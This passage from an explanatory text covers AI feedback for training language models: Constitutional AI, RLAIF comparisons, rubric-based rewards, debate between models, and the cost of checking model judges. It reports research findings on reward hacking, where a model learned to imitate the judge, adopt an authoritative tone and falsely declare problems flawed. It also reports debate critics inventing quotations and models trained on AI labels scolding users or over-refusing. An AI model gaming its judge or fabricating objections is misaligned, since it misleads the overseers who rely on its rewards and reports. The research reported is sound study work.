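The time savings were small too. Annotators spent 23 minutes on a hard mathematics question when working alone and 21 minutes when judging the larger model's critiques. At that speed, 10,000 judgements would take about 3,600 hours.

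## Can AI feedback take the place of human labels?

A language model can compare two answers in seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Researchers call these judgements AI feedback, and training on them reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). On short summaries and chat replies, people have liked models trained on AI feedback about as much as models trained on human labels. The method is less reliable in long training runs, because a model judge repeats the same mistakes and the system in training learns to exploit them.

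### How a principle becomes a label

To replace the people in the RLHF loop, a developer does the following:

1. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A program turns the prompt, both answers and a written principle into a multiple-choice question. The principle might ask which answer is less harmful.
3. A second language model, the labeller, reads the question. The program records the probabilities it gives to the replies "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1.
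4. The rescaled probability becomes the label for that pair.
5. A reward model learns from the labels, and the language model trains against it as in ordinary RLHF.

A person's choice records only which answer won, while the labeller's probabilities also record by how much. Suppose the labeller gives "A" a log-probability of −0.5 and "B" one of −1.2. These are probabilities of 0.61 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. The reward model then minimises

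$$-q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

where $q$ is the label (0.67), $d$ is the score of $A$ minus the score of $B$, and $\sigma(d)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that $A$ wins. The expression is smallest when $\sigma(d) = q$, which means a score gap of $\log(q/(1-q)) = 0.7$. That is exactly the gap between the two log-probabilities, so the labeller's confidence passes straight into the reward.

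AI feedback can cause problems when the labeller is too confident. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) let the labeller reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually ended by naming one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained models gave more extreme answers. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60% worked better, and it keeps the target score gap between two answers to at most $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

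The labeller may also favour whichever answer comes first. A common remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the results. If the labeller gives answer A 70% when A comes first and 40% when B comes first, the label for A is $(0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55$.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a harmless assistant that would explain its objections to a bad request instead of refusing to discuss it. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

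In the first stage, a model that RLHF had already made helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had the same model criticise its answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it, for four rounds per prompt. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, but a rewritten answer advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. The researchers trained a fresh language model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and a labeller compared them by the steps above, again using a random principle for each pair.

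The labeller produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. At 56 seconds each, the time annotators took in the study by He and colleagues, people would have needed about 2,800 hours to make them. But a good deal of the work was still human:

- People made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which would take about 2,100 hours at a similar speed.
- People wrote 42,496 of the provoking prompts. A model wrote the other 140,335 by imitating examples.
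- The researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the models what to do.
- Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to find out how good the trained models were.

AI labels replaced human labels in a little over half of the training comparisons, and the model that wrote the first answers and criticisms had learned from human comparisons.

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged the new model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Anthropic had changed its goal since collecting the human labels. Those labels came from an earlier project in which Anthropic asked workers for the more harmless reply, and workers often rewarded replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Anthropic asked workers to prefer a reply that explained its objection.

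This is better evidence that AI labels are flexible than that they are accurate. Anthropic would have had to write new instructions and collect the comparisons again to get human labels for the new goal, but its researchers got AI labels by editing a few sentences and rerunning the labeller. They developed the method partly to save that time.

After too much training against the AI labels, some models scolded users, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provoking prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

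### The same training with human and AI labels

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They labelled the same answer pairs twice, once with the original human choices and once with the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model on each set of labels and had people judge the results.

| What people judged | Human labels | AI labels |
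|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone.

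The AI labels performed this well even though they matched human choices less closely. A reward model trained on them predicted people's choices between summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels. For helpful replies, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Part of the gap is unsurprising because the test used choices from the same group of people who supplied the human labels. A reward model can score higher on such a test by learning that group's habits, which doesn't improve the model trained with it.

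A better labeller seemed to produce a better model. Adding detailed instructions and written reasoning raised the labeller's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of the model trained without these additions 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length. This is weak evidence because the researchers trained only two models for the test. They compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% rate at which people agree with each other about such summaries, but they tested the labeller only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident, which are easier than average.

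Even a poor labeller was useful. PaLM 2 Extra Small, which was the same size as the model being trained, agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but people preferred summaries from the model trained on its labels to those from the starting model 68% of the time. Random errors largely cancel out over tens of thousands of labels.

All of these outputs were short, and a person can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute or two. The experiments don't show whether AI labels would match expert labels for legal memos or engineering drawings.

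### Feedback without a pause

The same researchers also tried removing the reward model. In this version, which they call direct RLAIF, a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while training is under way. The score is the average rating weighted by probability,

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i),$$

so a labeller that gives 60% to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8 produces a score of 7.4. The score is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

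People preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. One likely reason is that a general-purpose language model, unlike a reward model trained on the early answers, doesn't go out of date as the answers change.

Training had to stop and wait for people because it needed on-policy feedback. Direct RLAIF supplies that feedback for every answer as soon as the system writes it, so for short texts, AI feedback removes the delay as well as most of the cost.

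### Price and speed

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of an AI label from the price of GPT-4. Each comparison used 830 tokens of input at $0.03 per thousand and 61 tokens of written reasoning at $0.06 per thousand, and they ran each one twice to cancel out the effect of the order of the responses. The total was about $0.06 per label, compared with their estimate of $0.67 for a human label.

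Prices have fallen since then. Sarr estimated in 2025 that an AI-labelled pair costs about $0.026, but his figure covers a whole small training run with a 70-billion-parameter model, including the training. His run made 49,077 calls to the model for $144, and 21,812 of those were judgements. The judging therefore cost about $64 for 10,906 pairs, or 0.6 cents a pair, which fits the figure of less than a cent in Lambert's textbook.

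The table applies these numbers to 100,000 comparisons and assumes two calls to the model for each one.

| Who judges | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, short replies | 1,600 hours of judging | $67,000 |
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices | Not published | $5,700 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model, at Sarr's rates | 235 processor-hours | $590 |

With 100 processors, the model would finish the short comparisons in less than two and a half hours. In the earlier example, 100 people needed about seven weeks to make the same number, mostly because of setup and turnarounds.

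Newer AI judges often write much more for each verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Google model judge each solution to a mathematics problem eight times. Early in training, its visible responses were about 3,000 words long, so each score took roughly 32,000 tokens, about 260 times as much text as in Lee and colleagues' method. The price of a reliable AI judgement has therefore fallen by less than the price of a token, though it is still far below what an expert would charge to check the same solution.

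Developers now use model judges for more than preference labels. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the technique spread first to testing models and more recently to rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that training for work such as creative writing and experiment design relies on experts' labels, models' ratings or both, and cites 2025 reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as examples. It adds that attempts to make model ratings more reliable often bring experts back to design the rubrics and choose the data.

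Cheap AI labels don't seem to have reduced spending on human work so far, judging by Mercor's rapid growth. Most of that growth probably came from expert work, though, rather than simple comparisons.

### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, nobody has to judge the outputs, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. Researchers call training on such signals reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. People still have to write the problems and tests, but developers can reuse them.

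Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs without a judge. Lambert gives two examples. In mathematics, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For instruction following, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A few lines of code can confirm which answer uses only lowercase letters, and that answer is preferred. In narrow areas like these, such pairs can work better than pairs a judge ranked for quality.

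But a check covers only what its designer thought to test. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a coding agent should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests, and shouldn't learn to do whatever it takes to pass them. Tests can also be wrong. While running debates about programming problems, Elasky and colleagues noticed that some tests in a public benchmark didn't match the written task, and they built a corrected version.

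Most useful tasks have no automatic check, so they still need a judge, either a person or a model.

### What model judges get wrong

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of order by showing AI labellers each pair of summaries in both orders. A labeller that considered only the content would pick the same summary each time. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the Small version in 21% and the Extra Small version in 56%. The largest model usually favoured the first summary and the other two usually favoured the second, so a developer can't apply one correction to every labeller.

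Length misleads both human and AI labellers. In the same experiments, summaries averaged 132 characters from the starting model, 161 from the model trained with human labels and 164 from the model trained with AI labels. Adjusting for length lowered each trained model's win rate by 12 percentage points. The problem also appeared with human labels, so AI labels aren't its only cause.

Model judges also tend to favour their own answers. Elasky and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lianmin Zheng and others, which found this tendency and showed that the order and length of answers also affected the judges' verdicts. The same judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, so good average agreement doesn't rule out consistent errors.

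A judge may also miss the same mistakes that the system makes. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a strong model answered hard programming and logic problems, and another copy of it checked the answers. The models solved 60–74% of the problems but scored 76–91% as checkers. Most of their checking errors were approvals of wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is worse for training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the system to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

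Averaging several of a model's judgements doesn't necessarily bring them closer to people's. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 written rationales for each pair of summaries and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how varied the rationales were. Extra votes correct errors only when the votes have different errors, as with the panels of AI judges in the debate experiments.

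### When training exploits the judge

These biases matter more in training than in a one-off test, because training pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards. Kenton and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, as might happen if developers used an older model to supervise a newer one.

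The problems had known answers, but the researchers used them only to measure what was happening. To track the judge's reliability they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = (a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{k\,(1-k)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, $c$ is the share of all solutions that are right, and $k$ is the share of all solutions the judge accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can make a nearly useless judge look good. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its coefficient is only 0.08.

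As training went on, the judge's coefficient fell steadily and the reward kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The model had learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge, use an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. About 90% of its solutions contained remarks imitating the judge 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

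Two results suggest that exploitation of the judge is hard to avoid. First, in a preliminary experiment, exploitation developed faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in RLHF, than when it judged one at a time. Christiano had recommended comparisons because their meaning stays stable as a system improves, but that doesn't help if the judge prefers one solution for reasons other than correctness. Second, tricks that fooled the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weak points are much the same for every question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on all the others.

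A developer with an answer key could stop at the peak. Without one, the developer sees only the rising reward.

### Debate with a model as the judge

Debate might help by giving the judge an opponent's criticism to consider. In an early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that model judges answered more questions about long texts correctly when the debaters had been trained to win debates. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

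Elasky and colleagues examined when a model judge benefits from a debate. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy decided whether it agreed, and both then argued their positions to a weaker judge. In the baseline, only the proposer argued. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its score for identifying right solutions and its score for identifying wrong ones. The table's last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among reviewed cases in which its verdict was correct.

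| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
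| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

A simpler judge prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, which shows how much such results depend on wording. In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critics were no better than the judges at this, and the judges checked less of the work themselves once they had a critic's opinion to report.

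In a forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, put the condition more simply, writing that the judge has to be above some threshold of capability. The judges' success rates when working alone fit this only partly. Among the programming judges, the one that benefited from debate solved 65% of the problems alone, and the others solved 59% and 52%. But both puzzle judges benefited after solving only 12.5% and 29% of the puzzles alone, so no single success rate works as a threshold for every task. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

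In these experiments, the critic's first message produced nearly all of the gain. A developer who only wants labels could therefore save money by stopping after one criticism. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the labels, so they couldn't see whether a system would learn to exploit a judge that reads both sides.

Two teams tested this in 2026 and got different results. Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau trained a Qwen model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections, and this exploitation of the judge worsened over time. Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept their judge reliable for much longer. They suspect the results differed because the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which led Wells's team to weaken it by limiting its hidden reasoning.

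In Kenton and colleagues' first attempts, the critic won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer objections, which the judge favoured. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words. They now think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

With the limits in place, training produced the following results on new problems.

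| Training signal | Peak share of correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
| Model judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the model judge and the automatic check, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't have to guess when to stop training.

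Extra rounds of debate helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply slowed it further, so that accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies add nothing, perhaps because they measured single verdicts rather than the effects of training.

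The debaters argued less honestly than the designers had hoped. The researchers had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned a reward only when the judge doubted the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. The reward also had a good effect. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, because correct solutions won more often. In both cases the reward outweighed the written instruction, so designers can't rely on a principle in a prompt to keep a debater honest.

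Debate also makes training slower. Only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. A critic limited to 100 words may also not have room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check every verdict, but a developer with an answer key would train on the key and wouldn't need a judge. Developers have to rely on a judge in areas without a clear right answer, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones. Developers also can't calculate a Matthews coefficient in those areas unless someone can say which verdicts were correct.

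## What human work remains when models do the labelling?

When a language model compares answers, people still have to define a good answer, check the model's verdicts, settle the cases it can't and watch for serious mistakes. AI feedback moves the bottleneck to these tasks, but most of this work grows with the number of subjects, rules and systems that someone has to check, whereas human labelling grows with the number of outputs. A developer who trains a chatbot on one set of principles therefore saves far more human work than one who trains a system to work in forty professions.

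### Writing the rules

Anthropic's constitution had 16 principles, which its researchers could write themselves. Specialised work often needs a separate rubric for each task. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and a model marks it as met or not met. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets,

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1 and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Training can use this number as the reward. An expert writes the rubric once, and a model can then apply it to any number of answers.

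Writing grading criteria can take a lot of human work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about 185 per physician, for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models handle medical conversations. The survey calls the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) recorded the hours of human work involved in evaluating software from Canvas Medical that turns recorded consultations into chart notes. For each case, a clinician compared three to five of the software's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric that captured the difference. A model then used the rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher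 than the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed.

Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on the rubrics over five months, or 17.7 minutes and $29.50 per accepted rubric. The final set kept two rubrics for each of 823 cases, so each rubric in use took about 33 minutes. The rubrics were then used to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of the software, 57,610 notes in all. That is about a minute of clinicians' time per note, while reading a typical transcript would take nearly two. Scoring further versions with the same rubrics lowers the time per note.

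But a rubric becomes less useful as the software improves. The median score rose from 84% for the software's first version to about 95% for the last three, and at least a quarter of the notes from those three got full marks. If a good note and an excellent one both get full marks, the rubric can't be used to train the software to prefer the excellent one, so someone has to write stricter criteria.

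Having a model apply a rubric costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. A Google model scored the answers for 50 steps of reinforcement learning, for about $12 in fees. At $29.50 per rubric, the clinicians in the previous study would have charged about $11,900 to write rubrics for that many prompts. That is about a thousand times as much, though the two kinds of rubric aren't equivalent.

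People still have to agree on what the words in a rubric mean before they write it. Cen and colleagues spent a year with more than 100 film-makers, game designers and other professionals defining over 200 terms for describing video. They decided, for example, that a bird's-eye view means one looking straight down, not just any view from a high place. Models and human annotators both need these definitions.

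This stage can also be small. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude do all the labelling in a study of why AI agents fail at long tasks. Claude read 96 records of failed runs and filled in 38 fields for each, following about four pages of instructions. A trial on 20 records exposed 14 places where the vocabulary didn't fit, such as runs that reached the right answer by a faulty process, and the researchers revised the instructions. They then compared Claude's labels with existing human labels for 88 of the runs.

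### Can a model write the rubrics?

Model-written drafts don't always save experts much time. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems that edit PowerPoint files, two language models drafted the rubrics, but six people spent about 150 hours revising them in two rounds. The researchers then had people make better and worse solutions to 30 of the tasks, scored the solutions with the rubrics and found more problems in the rubrics to fix.

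Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to leave people out. They work at Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data. Their method compares answers from a strong model and a weak one, on the assumption that the strong model's answers are usually better:

1. A model writes five rubrics for a task.
2. A second model marks the example answers against every criterion. If the strong model's answers meet a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's 33% of the time, the criterion has an edge of 0.47. The rubric with the highest average edge wins.
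3. The first model adds criteria. It takes some from the losing rubrics and some from the wording of the task. It also writes bad answers that the rubric might miss, and answers that meet every criterion but still leave something out.
4. The program removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet.

On five tests, scores from these rubrics agreed with human judgement 9% better than scores from the best rival automatic method. A small Qwen model trained on the new rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the rival's. This is progress, but Tkachenko and colleagues still measured the rubrics mostly against ones written by experts. Strong models' edge over weak ones also can't reveal a fault that both have equally often.

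Shah and colleagues also had a model write rubrics for their medical cases, at about two cents each. For early versions of the software, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other on how to rank the notes more closely than they agreed with the model's. For later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' as closely as the clinicians' agreed with each other. Part of the reason is that many of the later notes scored close to the maximum. This made the notes harder to rank, so clinicians agreed with each other less, and the model could more easily match their level of agreement.

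### Checking the judge

Suppose a model judge is right about 90% of the time, and a developer wants to measure its accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Experts label a random sample of outputs, and the developer counts how often the judge agrees with them. The sample needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} \approx 864$$

labels, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy and $E$ is the margin of error. The number of outputs that the judge will go on to score isn't in the formula. The same 864 labels are enough whether the judge scores a hundred thousand outputs or a hundred million.

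Serious mistakes need a different calculation because they may be too rare to appear in a small sample. Imagine a judge that sometimes approves dangerous medical advice. If it does this in a fraction $q$ of cases, the chance of finding no such mistake in $n$ cases is $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $q$, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

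To be reasonably confident that a model makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, people have to check about 30,000 cases and find none. If they find one, the sample has to grow to about 47,000.

The table converts these numbers into hours, at 57 seconds per judgement of short chat replies and 109 minutes per judgement of professional work.

| What the developer wants to show | Labels | Hours, short replies | Hours, professional work |
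|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 90%, to within 5 points | 138 | 2 | 250 |
| Accuracy near 90%, to within 2 points | 864 | 14 | 1,570 |
| Accuracy near 90%, to within 1 point | 3,457 | 55 | 6,280 |
| Serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 | 48 | 5,450 |
| Serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 | 475 | 54,500 |

For chat replies, even the strictest check takes one person about three months. For professional work it would take 27 years, so nobody is likely to do it with a random sample. A developer can instead look for mistakes where it expects them, which finds them faster but doesn't show how common they are overall.

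*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, comes close to the 2-point standard. Model judges labelled 21,600 responses, and three people each checked the same 1,000. One of the judges, GPT-5.5, agreed with the majority of the three people on 90.8% of the 997 usable responses, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The sample contained only 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing the request, so the margin for a single phrasing is about 4 points. Agreement was lowest for prompts with a hidden purpose.

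Many checks are much smaller. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that experts agreed with its model judges about 90% of the time on 100 pieces of writing, so the true figure could easily be 84% or 96%. For *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), two of the researchers checked 60 judgements and agreed with at least 95%. If they agreed with 57 of the 60, the true rate could be from about 86% to 98%. Checks of this size can identify a bad model judge but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

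Extra labels don't help if the labels are unreliable. The agreement between GDPval's graders implied that a single expert was right about 82% of the time on close comparisons. Measured against one expert's labels, a perfect judge would appear to be 82% accurate, and a judge that is really 90% accurate would appear to be about 76% accurate if its mistakes were unrelated to the expert's. A developer can correct for this by having several experts label each item, which multiplies the hours in the table.

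### Why the checks come back

The most obvious reason to repeat a check against human ratings is a change of judge model. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate audio recordings of customer-service calls. Three people and a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 209 recordings from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clear speech and natural intonation. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the recordings about as well, so a check of the rankings alone would have missed that it gave much lower scores for some qualities. On audio clarity, 34.9% of its ratings were within one point of the human average, compared with 89.0% for the older model.

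That second check took no extra human time, because the researchers ran the new model on recordings that people had already rated. A developer can reuse expert labels this way as long as the recordings still resemble the ones the judge will hear. It can't reuse the same labels indefinitely, though. If it tries fifty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with those labels, that prompt will look better than it is, and the developer will need new labels to find out by how much.

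Other changes do require new labels:

- **New outputs.** *BenGER* (2026) tested a model that grades legal essays in German. On whether the essay reached the right result, the model's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with human marks for essays by people, but 0.62 for essays by language models. A judge that passes a check on human writing may therefore do worse on the outputs that training produces.
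- **A new subject or quality.** *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that no single judge model was best on every measure. It recommends choosing and adjusting the judge separately for each subject and measure, and says that safety measures still need human validation.
- **A new policy.** Anthropic's old human labels rewarded refusals, so once it wanted its assistant to explain its objections instead, they could no longer show whether a judge was right.

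Experts need to answer some test questions only once, because the right answer doesn't depend on the system being tested. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tests AI agents on medical records with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Once experts have settled the answers, the researchers can rerun the test on any new agent. They need new expert answers only if the kind of case or the definition of a correct answer changes. Open-ended work, such as advice to a patient, has no fixed answer, so a new system's outputs need new judgements.

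### Choosing fewer items to label

Unell and colleagues try to get more out of each expert label with a method called Metric Match. Language models other than the judge first score every item, which costs little, and the program calculates how closely the judge agrees with them over the whole collection. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford to have labelled. Experts label the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure. The method assumes that this subset will also be typical of the judge's agreement with people.

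In tests on 15 sets of human ratings, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random choice, and developers could reach the same precision with about a third fewer labels. In a medical example, 25 labels were enough where 50 would otherwise have been needed. Unell and colleagues estimate that this saved $1,041.67, but they assume the doubtful rate of $500 an hour. At $150 an hour, the saving would be about $310.

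The method beats a random choice on average, but in single trials it did so only 53.8% of the time. Its advantage was largest with five or ten labels and had mostly disappeared by 50, so it doesn't reduce the 864 labels in the earlier example. Unell and colleagues used it to measure how well a judge's scores track people's, and they caution against treating that as accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's harsh ratings illustrate the difference, since a judge can put recordings in roughly the right order and still score them all too low.

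### Cases that have to go to people

A developer may not trust the judge with every case. Suppose that a team of experts can rule on 1,000 cases a week. If every case needs an expert, 1,000 cases a week is the limit. If only a quarter do, the same experts can support 4,000 cases. In general, if a fraction $f$ of cases must go to people, throughput can rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{f},$$

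however fast the model is. The limit is lower if the cases that reach people are the hard ones. If they take twice as long as the average case, the gain in the example is only twofold.

Chatrath and colleagues measured $f$ for their medical questions. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. They tried 16 agents on 750 cases, using half to set each agent's threshold and the other half to test whether the agent and clinicians together would be right at least 76% of the time. The last column of the table is $1/f$.

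| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a clinician | Largest possible gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 4.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 3.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 2.6 times |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 1.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | None |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work because its confidence is a poorer guide to when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, so no threshold could separate its good verdicts from its bad ones well enough. Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence predicted errors. A developer who wants to save human time may therefore do better with a judge whose confidence is a good guide to its errors than with a slightly more accurate one.

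The gains shrink quickly as standards rise. For a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician, which leaves a gain of less than 1.1 times. This result depends heavily on clinicians being right 90% of the time, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If clinicians were right more often, fewer cases would need them.

Training, unlike hospital work, doesn't need a verdict on every case. A developer can discard the cases on which the judge is unsure and train on the rest, and then $1/f$ is not a limit. But the system gets little feedback on the hard cases, as happens when debate verdicts are discarded.

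### From rater hours to engineering attention

Sayyad and colleagues at Salesforce estimate how a model judge would change their own routine for rating calls. A person needs six to eight minutes to rate a five-minute call, so having three people rate each of 100 calls a week takes about 35 hours. The model rates them for a few dollars, and people would still check 10% of the calls. The researchers say that the limit then moves from "rater hours to engineering attention" and that they could check 1,000 calls a week with the same raters.

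The raters could review 10% of 1,000 calls, since that is the 100 they handle now. But the researchers also reserve full human review for two qualities that neither people nor the model rated reliably. People would have to listen to all 1,000 calls to rate those, which would take three raters about 250 hours a week. The company can only achieve the tenfold gain if it stops reporting these two qualities until someone rewrites their definitions, as Sayyad and colleagues recommend. That rewriting is part of the engineering attention.

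The evidence for trusting the model on the other qualities is also weaker than it looks. On how well the agent handled accents, 92.3% of the model's ratings were within one point of the human average. But that average was 4.88 out of 5, so a judge that always answered 5 would have done about as well. In a test of clarity ratings on deliberately distorted audio, people detected the worst kind of distortion in all eight clips that had it, and the model detected it in none. Sayyad and colleagues suggest that a simple program could detect this distortion and send those calls to people, but someone first had to discover that the model missed it.

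### What happened to code review

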